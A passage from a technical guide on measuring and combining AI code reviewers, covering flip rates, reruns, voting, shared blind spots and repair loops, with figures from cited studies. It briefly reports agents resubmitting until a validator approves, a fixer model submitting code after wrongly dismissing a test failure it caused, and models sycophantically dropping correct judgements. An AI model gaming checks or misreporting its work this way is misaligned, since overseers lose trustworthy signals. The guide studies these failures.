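A rerun changes the outcome only when the first run rejects and the second approves, which happens in half of the pairs that disagree. By the same reasoning, one rerun lowers the false rejection rate by half of the flip rate on sound changes. This makes rerunning tempting, because developers see at once that a second run has cleared their sound change, while the additional defects that reruns let through come to light later, if at all.

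A zero flip rate doesn't by itself show that a validator is good. The validator in the third row has a permanent gap that repeated runs would never reveal, while the one in the first row would catch almost every defect if the team ran it several times and took any rejection seriously.

### Measuring the flip rate

A team can measure its validator's flip rate in a few steps:

1. Collect changes from the team's own repositories that people have already established to be defective or sound. Keep the two groups apart, since a flip has opposite consequences in each.
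2. Freeze the code, the description, the validator's instructions, its tools and, as far as the provider allows, the model version. Before each run, remove the comments from earlier runs and clear any stored results or notes. Otherwise the second run may read the first verdict, or simply return it.
3. Run the validator at least five times on each change, which is the minimum Ayyagari recommends for AI judges. Spread the runs over busy and quiet hours, because the load on the server can affect the answers. Save the verdict, the findings, the files the validator opened and the model version that the service reports. Record a crash or timeout as a failed run, not as a rejection.
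4. For each change, calculate the share of pairs of runs that disagree. With n runs and k rejections, this is 2k(n − k) ÷ (n(n − 1)). For a change that the validator rejected in four of five runs, it is 2 × 4 × 1 ÷ 20 = 40%. The flip rate for each group is the average over its changes.

The precision of the measured flip rate depends more on the number of changes than on the number of runs. If a team runs 30 changes twice and sees no flips, the true flip rate could still be almost 10%. Running the same 30 changes another ten times would give a better estimate for those changes, but it wouldn't make them any more typical of the team's work.

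It also helps to compare the findings behind matching verdicts. If a validator rejects a change for the directory-name hole in one run and for the error messages in the next, its flip rate on that change is zero, but the coding agent gets a different problem to fix each time.

If the flip rate is too high, replaying saved runs helps locate the cause. The team gives the model exactly the text it had before it reached its verdict, including the files and tool results, and asks for the verdict again. If the verdicts still disagree, the variation comes from sampling or from the server, and a lower temperature may reduce it. If they now agree, the model probably opened different files, got different tool results or wrote different summaries earlier in the runs. A fixed list of files to read would then help more than a lower temperature.

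Running the same set of changes again after a model update shows whether the update has altered the validator. Suppose the old version gives different verdicts on 10% of the changes when run twice, and the new version's verdicts differ from the old one's on 11%. The extra percentage point is not evidence that the update altered the validator. But if nearly all the differing verdicts went from reject to approve, the new version is more lenient, even though the overall rate of disagreement is almost the same.

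### When a rerun is legitimate

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, compare agents' behaviour to flaky tests, which pass or fail without any change in the program. They note that when a run fails, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause is a real defect, random sampling or a fault in the environment. Developers are therefore often right to distrust a surprising rejection. But nobody reruns a surprising approval, so a defective change can be rerun after each rejection until it happens to pass, and that approval then stands.

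A workable rule is to allow a rerun only for a reason that would apply equally to an approval. Valid reasons include a run that crashed, timed out or couldn't reach one of its tools, and a real change to the code, the task description or the available evidence. If the team has changed the validator, it should rerun it on every open change, including those the old version approved. Disagreeing with the verdict isn't a valid reason. An author who disagrees should answer the finding, for example with a test showing that the reported failure doesn't occur, or ask a human to overrule it. The rejection stands until one of those happens, even if a later run approves the change.

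The software should help enforce the rule. Many validators run automatically whenever the author submits a new version, so adding a blank line is enough to get another attempt. A coding agent that resubmits until something passes can do this dozens of times in an hour without trying to cheat. The system should carry unresolved findings over to the new version and close them only when the relevant code has changed or somebody has answered them. It should also show the human reviewer every verdict, since an approval on the fourth attempt is weaker evidence than an approval on the first.

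### Repeating the same mistake

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran each coding agent five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent based on GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, but on 19 of the tasks, all five patches failed the project's tests. A team that treated agreement between runs as a sign of success would have wrongly trusted the agent on those 19 tasks.

Mehta also found that failed patches for the same task were much more alike than patches for different tasks, and concluded that the agent misread the problem in the same way each time. The comparison overstates the resemblance, since any two patches for the same bug are likely to touch the same code. But five failures out of five on so many tasks are hard to explain by chance, particularly as the agents ran with some randomness (a temperature of 0.5).

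Validators repeat errors too. One application in Snyk's benchmark contained a function that appeared to run a database query built from user input but only printed the query and returned an empty list. All 25 runs of the Claude models reported an SQL injection there, a vulnerability that lets an attacker alter a database query. In another application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that was missing from Snyk's list of vulnerabilities but that Tal and colleagues think is probably real. Repetition therefore couldn't distinguish the false report from the probably real one. On the second application, Opus 4.6 at high effort also got the same score in all five runs while missing every path-traversal vulnerability on the list, the type that the /safedir function has.

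*Reliability without Validity* (2026) shows the same thing across 14 AI judges that compared pairs of answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was the most repeatable on both benchmarks, but on one of them, JudgeBench, swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict in 37% of cases. The figure was about 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were almost as repeatable. Fixed rules can also be consistent but inaccurate. VeeReview's rule for unit tests never changed its answer, but it agreed with the human labels on only 44% of the pull requests.

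A team that reduces its validator's flip rate should therefore measure recall again. For instance, setting the temperature to zero makes the validator favour its most probable line of reasoning. If it used to catch a certain defect in 40% of runs, it may now miss that defect almost every time.

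## Using several reviewers: merging, voting and shared blind spots

Variation between runs can also be useful. If a validator catches a certain defect in 40% of its runs, three runs will catch it at least once 78% of the time, as long as the runs are independent. But how a team combines the three reviews into one decision affects the rates of both missed defects and false alarms.

### Three ways to combine reviews

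The simplest way to combine reviews is to keep every finding, so that one objection rejects the change. Voting keeps only findings that enough reviewers report. A third method uses an adjudicator, another agent that checks the findings against the code and combines the ones it confirms.

Take the invented team again, with 200 defective changes, 800 sound ones, and a validator that rejects 80% of the defective changes and 15% of the sound ones. If three runs are independent, the probability that all three miss a defect is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so rejecting on any objection catches 99.2%. But a sound change then gets through only if all three runs approve it, and the probability of that is 0.85³, or 61.4%. In a majority vote, a change that each run rejects with probability p has this chance of rejection:

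probability of at least two rejections in three runs = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

| Rule | Defective changes rejected | Sound changes rejected | False approvals (of 200) | False rejections (of 800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 80% | 15% | 40 | 120 |
| Reject if any of three runs rejects | 99.2% | 38.6% | 2 | 309 |
| Reject if at least two reject | 89.6% | 6.1% | 21 | 49 |
| Reject only if all three reject | 51.2% | 0.3% | 98 | 3 |
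| Any run rejects and an adjudicator agrees | 94.2% | 9.6% | 12 | 77 |

The last row assumes an adjudicator that upholds 95% of the correct rejections and 25% of the wrong ones. Both rates are invented, and a less accurate adjudicator could easily do worse than a vote. An adjudicator also can't recover a defect that every reviewer missed, and it lowers recall each time it dismisses a real finding.

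Majority voting reduces both kinds of error here, but only because each run is right more often than not. When each run is more likely to miss a defect than catch it, voting makes a miss even more likely. For example, if each run has a 30% chance of catching a subtle defect, the chance that at least two of three runs catch it is only 21.6%. Keeping every finding from all three runs would raise the chance of catching it to 65.7%.

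GitHub compares voting with adjudication in *More agents, fewer blind spots*, a November 2026 post that Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) reproduces. In its example, three reviewers examine a pull request that caches product records. All three report that the code passes the 60-second expiry time in seconds to a cache that expects milliseconds. Two report that renaming a product leaves the old name in the cache. One wrongly warns that a missing product will crash the page, but a file outside the pull request already handles that case.

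In this example, a threshold of two votes keeps all the real bugs and removes the false alarm. With a threshold of one, the false alarm stays, and with a threshold of three, the renaming bug disappears. But voting works here only because the false alarm happened to get the fewest votes. If just one reviewer had noticed the renaming bug, voting couldn't have distinguished it from the false alarm, but an adjudicator could have done so by opening the other file. GitHub found that adjudication produced better findings than voting, but it takes longer and costs more.

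Voting also requires a program to recognise when two reviewers have described the same problem. GitHub uses a language model for this. If the model treats two descriptions of one bug as different findings, each gets a single vote and the vote may discard both.

A team must also decide whether to count verdicts or findings. Suppose three runs reject the /safedir function, one because of directories with similar names, one because of symbolic links and one because of its error messages. A vote on verdicts rejects the function unanimously, but a vote on findings with a threshold of two discards all three objections because each came from only one run. A system that approves any change with no remaining findings would then approve the function, although two of the three objections are right.

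In Anthropic's code reviewer, several agents look for bugs in parallel and a separate group of agents votes on each finding, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of a post by the company. The system posts a comment only if enough voters agree. A bug that only one agent noticed can still be reported, because the voters just have to confirm it, which is usually easier than discovering it.

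The difference could be large for subtle bugs. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing a bug, and each of three voters has an 80% chance of confirming it once someone points it out. If at least two voters must confirm the bug, it is reported about 59% of the time (65.7% × 89.6%), compared with 21.6% if at least two reviewers must notice it unprompted. This again assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent.

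### What changes when runs share blind spots

Runs of the same validator aren't independent in the way the table assumes, because some defects are hard for it every time. Three validators can each catch 80% of the defects in a single run and still gain very different amounts from repetition:

| Validator | One run | Any of three runs | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every defect in 80% of runs | 80% | 99.2% | 89.6% |
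| Catches 150 obvious defects in 95% of runs and 50 subtle ones in 35% | 80% | 93.1% | 81.5% |
| Never catches 20 of the 200, and catches the rest in 89% of runs | 80% | 89.9% | 86.9% |

In the last row, no number of runs can detect more than 90% of the defects. Three runs already come within a fraction of a percentage point of that limit, so further runs would add almost nothing except false alarms.

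The middle row is the example from the discussion of tests, where a team's tests could remove the obvious defects before the validator ran. Even with the obvious defects included, majority voting barely helps, because it catches a few more of them but misses a few more of the subtle ones. If tests do remove the obvious defects, voting lowers the catch rate. A single run catches 35% of the remaining 50 defects, and a majority of three catches 28%. A team with good tests therefore has more reason to keep every finding and use an adjudicator.

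False alarms can be systematic too. If a validator rejects the same 15% of sound changes in every run, those changes will be rejected under any voting rule. In Snyk's benchmark, the Claude models reported the same false SQL injection in every run, so no vote across runs would have removed it.

GitHub says that returns from repeating the same reviewer start to diminish after the third run, but this can happen even if the reviewer has no blind spots. In GitHub's example, a reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a bug. If the runs are independent, that chance rises to 84% with two runs and 94% with three, so a fourth could add less than four percentage points. To find a blind spot, a team has to check which known defects the reviewer still misses after many runs.

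### Repeated reviews on real pull requests

Zeng and colleagues used a language model to combine repeated reviews of the same pull request into a single report, keeping only the points it judged valid. This raised F1 on SWR-Bench by up to 43.67%, the best result among the combinations they tried. The increase is relative, so an F1 of 12.5%, about the average for a simple prompt on that benchmark, would become 18%.

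On this benchmark, few known problems turned up in all five runs of one model, so a unanimous vote would have discarded most of what that model found.

GitHub has results from much larger numbers of pull requests. It tested its Lite and Balanced tiers on 1.4 million of them in September and October 2026, and the more thorough Max tier on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft. According to the post that Releasebot reproduces, every tier uses the same tools and the same review prompt, so the reviewers within a tier differ only by chance or by model:

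| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 × GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 × GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 × GPT-6.1 Sol, 2 × Claude Opus 5.5, 2 × GPT-6 Astra |
| How it combines findings | Voting | Adjudicator (GPT-6 Astra) | Adjudicator (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Precision | 69% | 75% | 73% |
| Estimated recall | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Findings per review | 1.24 | 1.14 | 2.01 |
| Critical findings that developers fixed | 59.9% | 70.0% | 76.3% |
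| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |
| Median time | 3.8 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 12.4 minutes |

Multiplying precision by findings gives the number of real problems each tier reports. Lite and Balanced both report about 0.86 per review, but Balanced raises fewer false alarms (0.29 per review against 0.38). Balanced costs $1.23 more on average, so a team pays about $12 for each false alarm it avoids. That is a good price if a false alarm takes an engineer 40 minutes, as in the earlier example. Max reports about 1.47 real problems per review, and each one beyond what Balanced reports costs about $13.

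These prices are rough, especially for Max. Engineers at GitHub and Microsoft may write different code from GitHub's customers, and may be more willing to act on comments from their own company's tool. The figures for Lite and Balanced are also slightly inconsistent. If both tiers reviewed similar pull requests and reported the same number of real problems, their recall should be the same, but GitHub puts it at 57% and 61%.

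GitHub estimates recall by comparing Copilot's findings with the problems that people and other agents found in the same pull request. A problem that none of them found doesn't count against Copilot. If those other agents run on the same models as Copilot or similar ones, they will often miss the same problems, and the estimate will be too high. The 67% for Max is best read as a share of the problems that people or other agents found.

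The number of reviewers, the models and the way of combining findings all change between tiers, so comparing the tiers also can't show which of these matters. GitHub suggests Lite for frequent checks during development, and Max as a final pass where a missed bug would cost more than the review. When GitHub launched the first two tiers, it recommended Balanced for complex logic, security-sensitive code and changes that affect several services.

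### Does a different model help?

GitHub's test on ReviewBench isolates the effect of mixing models better than its tiers do, because it compared repeated runs of one model with combinations of two at the same price. The best single-model arrangement found 61.3% of critical bugs and the best two-model combination found 66.2%, a gain equal to about one in eight of the bugs the single-model arrangement missed.

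The size of that gain is less certain than its direction. GitHub counted single-model arrangements among the possible combinations, so the combined result could not be lower than the single-model result. It also picked the best arrangement from a larger set, which makes the score more likely to be inflated by chance. If the benchmark contains 200 critical bugs, the gap is about ten bugs. Testing on new pull requests would show how much of the gap remains.

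Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, held the number of reviews constant instead of the price. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Song's logs indicate that the same model then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Claude and three models from other developers reviewed the work in 900 sessions, some with the original request and some without it. A program matched their findings to the planted errors:

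| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, in the session that wrote the work | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude, second pass in the same session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session, with the request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, fresh session, without the request | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without the request | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
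| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the request | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4, without the request | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |

No other model was significantly better than a fresh Claude session as a single reviewer. But when Song combined two reviews and kept every finding, one Claude session and one GPT-5.4 session matched 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude sessions matched 64 (42.7%), a gap too large to put down to chance. That mixed pair was one of the better ones among the repeated runs, but even the worst mixed pair, at 44.7%, matched more errors than the best pair of Claude sessions.

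GPT-5.4 may simply have been the stronger reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 sessions matched 76 of 145 errors (52.4%), and replacing one with a Claude session raised the total only to 82 (56.6%), a difference that could be due to chance. A team using the weaker of two models as its validator may therefore gain more by switching to the stronger one than by mixing them.

The two models also missed many of the same errors. In the run that gave the 56.7%, Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors (150 × 94/150 × 86/150), but they both missed 65. Some errors are hard for any reviewer, and using a model from another developer reduces shared misses but doesn't eliminate them.

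Other work suggests this overlap will persist as models improve. Song summarises a 2025 study in which Kim and colleagues analysed more than 350 language models, largely on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. The 60% figure doesn't carry over to code review, because choosing the same wrong option is different from overlooking the same bug. But the trend is a reason to measure the overlap again after each model update.

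Song's results favour a second model less on code alone. On the ten code samples, Claude in a fresh session had a higher F1 (40.7%) than GPT-5.4 with the request (37.2%) or without it (29.8%). With the request, GPT-5.4 found slightly more errors than Claude but raised more false alarms. Every model from another developer beat Claude on the tutorials, which count as much towards the 56.7% as the code does. Ten samples are too few to settle which model reviews code better, but they give reason to doubt that the full gain would appear on pull requests.

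The measurements have other weaknesses, some of which favour the mixed pair. In the run behind the 56.7%, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, while the other models mostly wrote in Korean. The matching program compared words with a Korean list, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. The program could also credit a finding for naming the right line even if it described a different problem. Song didn't check the matches by hand, and the records of Claude's reviews don't include the model's raw output.

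A second model also adds its own mistakes. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 9.4% of the other models' false alarms to gaps in their knowledge. In these cases, the models most often claimed that a feature or tool in the work didn't exist. A code reviewer could similarly reject a call to a library function added after its training. An adjudicator running on the same model may have the same gap and uphold the complaint unless it can look up the function.

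### Different instructions for the same model

Many teams, including Cloudflare, run the same model with different instructions, such as one set for security and another for performance. This can get the model to check for problems that a general reviewer would never look for. But the instructions don't change the model's knowledge, so a model that misses the fact that "/safedir_old" begins with "/safedir" will still miss it when told to review for security.

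Voting makes little sense among specialists, because only one of them is looking for any given problem. Systems usually keep all the specialists' findings instead, so the false alarms add up. If each of seven specialists independently objects to 5% of sound code changes, at least one will object to about 30% of them. This is why such systems depend heavily on a good coordinator.

In *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*, Rajan (2025) gives a mathematical argument for using specialised checkers. Let B indicate whether a program has a bug, and let A₁ to Aₙ be the reports of n checkers. The mutual information I(A₁, …, Aₙ; B) measures how much the reports together reduce uncertainty about B. Rajan's theorem assumes that the checkers are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the program has a bug, one checker's report gives no further information about another's.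 Under this assumption, all the reports together carry more information than any one of them, and each new checker adds less than the one before.

The first part of the theorem requires few assumptions, because extra reports can never reduce the information available, even if the checkers are copies of one another. But a team acts on a verdict, and a bad rule for combining reports can make verdicts worse despite the extra information. The assumption of independence is hard to satisfy. If some bugs are difficult for every checker, the checkers' misses are correlated, as Claude's and GPT-5.4's were.

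In Rajan's experiment, four reviewers combined were slightly less accurate than the best one alone. The system, CodeX-Verify, has four "agents" for correctness, security, performance and style, which are sets of static analysis rules, not language models. Rajan tested all 15 combinations on 29 programs and reports that accuracy rose from an average of 32.8% for one agent to 72.4% for all four. But the correctness agent alone scored 75.9%, a difference of one program from all four together, and correctness with performance scored 79.3%.

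The average for one agent is low because the system's rules don't let two of the four, the performance and style agents, reject a program alone. Each of those two scored 17.2%, about what a checker would get by approving everything in a set with five faulty programs for each sound one. Most of the 39.7-point gain therefore comes from the comparison with agents that could only approve.

On a larger set of 99 programs, the full system caught 76.1% of the bugs and rejected half of the sound programs. Rajan cites low correlations between the agents' scores (0.05 to 0.25, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together exactly) as evidence that the agents detect different bugs. But rules that look for different patterns would have low correlations even if they were bad at detecting bugs. We can also infer little from this result about several language models that all look for the same bugs, which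 is the usual case when a team adds reviewers.

### When the author and the reviewer are the same model

When reviewers share a blind spot, one can't catch what another misses. The problem is worse if the coding agent shares it too. If the agent treats a comparison of a path's first characters as enough to protect /safedir, it will write that comparison, and a validator that makes the same mistake will approve it.

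GitLab, whose platform hosts and tests code, recommends reviewing with a separate model, or at least in a fresh session without access to the author's reasoning. A fresh session stops the reviewer from simply accepting the author's explanation. Song's results suggest that the benefit can be small. Claude's F1 was 28.6% in a fresh session without the request and 27.1% in the session that wrote the work, which isn't a significant difference. The two kinds of session also found much the same errors, with 59.9% of the errors that either found common to both. The overlap between two sessions of the same kind was about as large. The overlap between Claude in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 with the request was 46.1%.

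Reviewing twice in the same session is inadvisable, because Claude's second pass, at 21.7%, was the only arrangement that did significantly worse than a fresh session without the request. Withholding the request is harder to recommend, because it made little difference to GPT-5.4 and a validator that doesn't know the task can't detect that the change leaves part of it out.

Trębacz and colleagues give the best-known figures on a model that reviews its own code. OpenAI's coding agent and its reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that the agent wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments lead to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests by people. They conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on the agent's code, but acknowledge that they did not measure this directly and that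 the two groups of pull requests differ.

The comparison can't reveal a shared blind spot, because a defect the reviewer misses produces no comment for anyone to act on. The seven-point gap also has several possible explanations. For example, the reviewer may be wrong more often about its own model's code, or people may take less care with changes an agent wrote.

Their experiment with token budgets comes closer because it measured recall. Recall dropped faster on the agent's code, which could reflect a shared blind spot, but that code may just contain subtler mistakes. An earlier OpenAI reviewer had also supplied the known issues, so the test excluded any defect that OpenAI's models consistently miss.

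Anthropic's experience is more encouraging. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code and also reviews it. @IT reports that from June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. Reversals include defects that the reviewer missed, if somebody noticed them later. But each change also goes through tests, a separate security review and a gradual release, so the fall can't be credited to the reviewer alone. It also doesn't show whether a different model would have caught more.

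Song's experiment also leaves this question open. Claude planted the errors on purpose, so it could recognise them as errors, at least when it wrote them. A real blind spot is a mistake the model makes because it doesn't see anything wrong.

A direct test needs two coding agents and two reviewers, with each reviewer examining both agents' code. The defects should be the agents' own mistakes, which the team has identified from failing tests or later failures, and not from either reviewer's comments. Suppose the reviewers' recall comes out like this:

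| | Defects in agent A's code | Defects in agent B's code |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer on A's model | 55% | 70% |
| Reviewer on B's model | 65% | 60% |

Across the whole table, recall averages 57.5% when the author and reviewer share a model and 67.5% when they don't, so sharing a model lowers recall by 10 points. In the first row alone, A's model has 15 points lower recall on its own code than on B's. Part of that gap arises because A's defects are harder to find, with the two reviewers averaging 60% recall on them and 65% on B's. OpenAI's comparison has only one reviewer, so it can't separate the effect of sharing a model from the difficulty of the defects.

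## Sending findings back to the coding agent, and when to stop

In the repair loop, a rejected change goes back to the coding agent and then returns to the validator. A program called a harness runs the agents and passes messages between them. *The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) describes how, each time an agent stops, the harness decides whether the work is really finished or should continue, in the same session or a new one.

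### How a repair goes wrong

The AI company Imbue tested a repair loop on tasks from SWE-bench Pro, with one agent writing a patch, another reviewing it and a third, the fixer, acting on the comments. In one example from Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), Claude Opus wrote a patch that correctly fixed how a web browser reads colour percentages. The reviewer reasonably asked for tests. The fixer, the weaker model Claude Sonnet, added them but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. Sonnet noticed the failure, concluded that its edits hadn't caused it, and submitted the code.

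Across all the tasks, review and repair didn't significantly change the average score. Imbue also ran the reviewer on 15 patches that already passed every test. The reviewer reported problems in eight of them, but six of those eight reports were requests for more tests. The repairs broke one patch. Fifteen patches are too few to estimate how often repairs break working patches.

Sonnet made larger edits when it received longer review comments. It changed 46 lines on average with the reviewer's full reasoning and 19 with a summary, while Opus changed about ten either way. On one task, Sonnet changed four lines when given the summary, and the score stayed at 16 of 17 tests. With the full reasoning, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the score fell to 8. Telling the fixer to act only when it was confident in the fix prevented such severe failures. Imbue recommends that people deal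 with the findings the fixer skips.

A coding agent may also accept a finding that is wrong. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had five Gemini models assess code patches, then sent them a mistaken complaint from a simulated user. On one benchmark, the models abandoned a correct position in 9% to 28% of cases. They almost never did so when they had written down their claims, evidence and confidence before reading the complaint. Writing these down afterwards helped very little, and telling an agent to stand firm made it reject valid corrections too.

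A validator's findings are usually more specific than a user's "that's wrong", so these rates may not apply to a repair loop. But a team can easily copy the method. Before it sees any findings, the coding agent records what it has checked. If a finding gives no failing case, the agent asks for one before editing.

### Why another round can do harm

Suppose a change is sound, and the validator has a 15% chance of rejecting it in each round, the false rejection rate of the invented team. If the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one rejection in five rounds is:

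1 − 0.85⁵ = 56%

A correct code change can easily go through five reviews if every new version triggers one, even when the author has only merged in other people's recent work. Each false rejection can then prompt an unnecessary edit.

Stopping at the first approval avoids most of these edits. But if the agent never fixes a defect, each round gives the validator another chance to miss it, just as rerunning the validator does. A defect that the validator catches in 80% of runs has a 67% chance of getting through within five rounds.

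Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, give a formula for when another revision does more harm than good. Let q be the share of programs that are correct now, α the chance that a revision corrects a wrong program, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one:

change in q = (1 − q) × α − q × β

Revising reduces the number of sound changes when q is greater than α ÷ (α + β). If revising fixes 40% of defective changes (α) and breaks 10% of sound ones (β), the threshold is 80%, which is also the share of the invented team's changes that are sound before review. Revising all 1,000 changes would fix 80 and break 80. Revising only the 280 that the validator rejects would fix 64 and break 12. The benefit of the repair loop therefore depends on how well the validator picks out the changes that need repair.

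Gao and colleagues tested what happens when revision continues regardless by making a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, revise 30 faulty Python functions three times each, over five runs. When the model received up-to-date test results, 82.0% of the programs (123 of 150) were correct after one revision but only 67.3% (101) after two, so the second revision broke at least 22 correct programs. The share that had been correct at some point rose to 84.7%. A harness can avoid this loss by saving the last version that passed its checks and returning to it if a later version fails.

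Outdated feedback did even more damage. In a test with a 14-billion-parameter model, Gao and colleagues gave the model a correct program with failures from an earlier, faulty version. The model broke the program in 34 of 135 cases, but in only 4 of 135 when the feedback was current. In one case, it brought back a bug that an earlier revision had fixed. A harness that carries unresolved findings into a new version should therefore record which version each finding describes and have the validator recheck it before the agent acts on it. When Gao and colleagues required every patch to pass extra tests before the harness accepted it, no correct programs broke, but the model also repaired fewer wrong ones.

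### Self-checks, forced rechecks and a separate critic

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of adding checks to a coding agent. They tested seven coding models on about 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and about 30 from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Their designs run from level L0, where the agent only receives instructions to check its work, to L3, where a separate critic examines it. The table shows the average change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points, and the cost relative to the same agent without added checks:

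| Level | What the harness does | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Tells the agent at the start to check its work | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–1.08× |
| L1 | Reminds the agent during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–1.12× |
| L2 | Asks for a recheck while there is still time for repairs | +4.8 | +4.1 | 1.13–1.20× |
| L2 | Rejects the agent's attempt to finish | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.76× |
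| L3 | Has a separate critic return findings | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.25× |

In the automatic rejections at L2, no critic examines the work, so the agent learns only that it should continue. When the rejection looked like a message from a user, agents then changed files in 86% to 96% of runs. Some of these edits fixed real mistakes, and the average result improved, but the agents did much more work. The effect also varied widely. GLM-5.2 gained 9 to 14 points on SWE-bench Verified from the three rejection designs and nothing on Terminal-Bench.

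The L3 critic was a cheap model that started in a fresh session, ran its own checks and couldn't edit the work. In one task, an agent had translated a COBOL program into Python and tested it successfully. The critic tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where the original didn't. The agent reproduced the failure, fixed it and passed the benchmark's tests. In other cases the critic couldn't help, for instance when the agent ran out of time before finishing the repair.

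More rounds of criticism brought diminishing returns. On Terminal-Bench, agents solved 62.7% of tasks with one round, 65.6% with two and 66.1% with four. The last two rounds added about three successes in roughly 600 runs, which could easily be chance. When four critics each reviewed the work once, agents solved 65.8%, at a total cost 19% lower than that of four rounds. The researchers chose tasks that made improvements and regressions easier to observe, so the gains may be smaller on ordinary work.

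A verifier can also intervene before the agent has finished. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score each action a coding agent proposes, such as opening a file or running a test. If the score is low, the agent generates alternatives and the verifier picks one. The verifier chooses actions instead of returning findings as it would in a repair loop, but developers still have to decide how often it should check.

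On all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, the coding model MiniMax-M2.7 resolved 75.47% without a verifier and 77.20% with the selective verifier. The selective verifier compared alternatives at 3.43% of steps and added 9% to the cost. When the coding model compared its own alternatives at every step, it resolved 75.27% at 3.35 times the cost. The gain from selective checking is less than nine issues, and results varied by about a percentage point between runs. Zou and colleagues also tuned the verifier's threshold on 202 issues from the same benchmark. But the verifier produced a similar gain on a second coding model without separate tuning, which makes the result more credible.

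In one setting, the agent knew that a verifier would choose among its proposals and was instructed to make them diverse. It resolved 70.2% of issues with three proposals per step and 69.2% with five, both well below the baseline. Zou and colleagues found that the agent departed most from its usual way of working when it moved from exploring the code to fixing it. The experiment introduced the knowledge of the verifier and the diversity instruction together, so it doesn't show which caused the drop.

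### Seventeen passes over one change

Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, reports a much longer loop. The task was to let an AI request continue after the user closed its panel, in an application of 717,725 lines whose design assumed that the panel stayed open. The change touched 189 files. No existing tests described the new behaviour, and nobody reviewed the code. Instead, the agent wrote a specification and revised it over 14 cycles. After it had written the code, fresh sessions of the same agent compared the code with the specification and corrected what they found:

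| Pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 10 | 12 | 9 | 21 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 13 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Abenhaïm stopped after two passes in a row with no findings. He then ran the program for the first time and saw no bugs then or in about thirty later sessions. The whole operation took three days and cost $2,430.

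The number of problems found per pass didn't fall steadily. A rule that ended the loop when a pass found fewer than three problems would have stopped it after the fifth pass, with 62 of the 116 corrections still to come. Nobody independently checked that all 116 corrections fixed real defects, and some may have repaired damage from earlier corrections.

Two empty passes are good evidence against defects that the validator usually notices. If a pass has an 80% chance of finding a given defect, two independent passes will both miss it only 4% of the time. If the chance is 30%, both will miss it 49% of the time, and if the validator never notices that kind of defect, no number of passes will find it. The passes also can't reveal a mistake in the specification, because the validator treats the specification as correct. Pass 15 made ten corrections, so only two passes examined the final code.

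The thirty sessions of use and the application's older test suite, which showed no regressions, are separate evidence. But Abenhaïm's company distributes the agent, and the study covers only one task. The study shows that a long loop can end in working software, but not how often that happens.

### Repairing one attempt or choosing among several

A team can also have coding agents make several attempts at a task and use the validator to pick the best. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, did this on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Their verifier compares attempts in pairs and scores each on a 20-point scale. It averages all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each, rather than taking the most probable score, so attempts that would otherwise tie get different scores.

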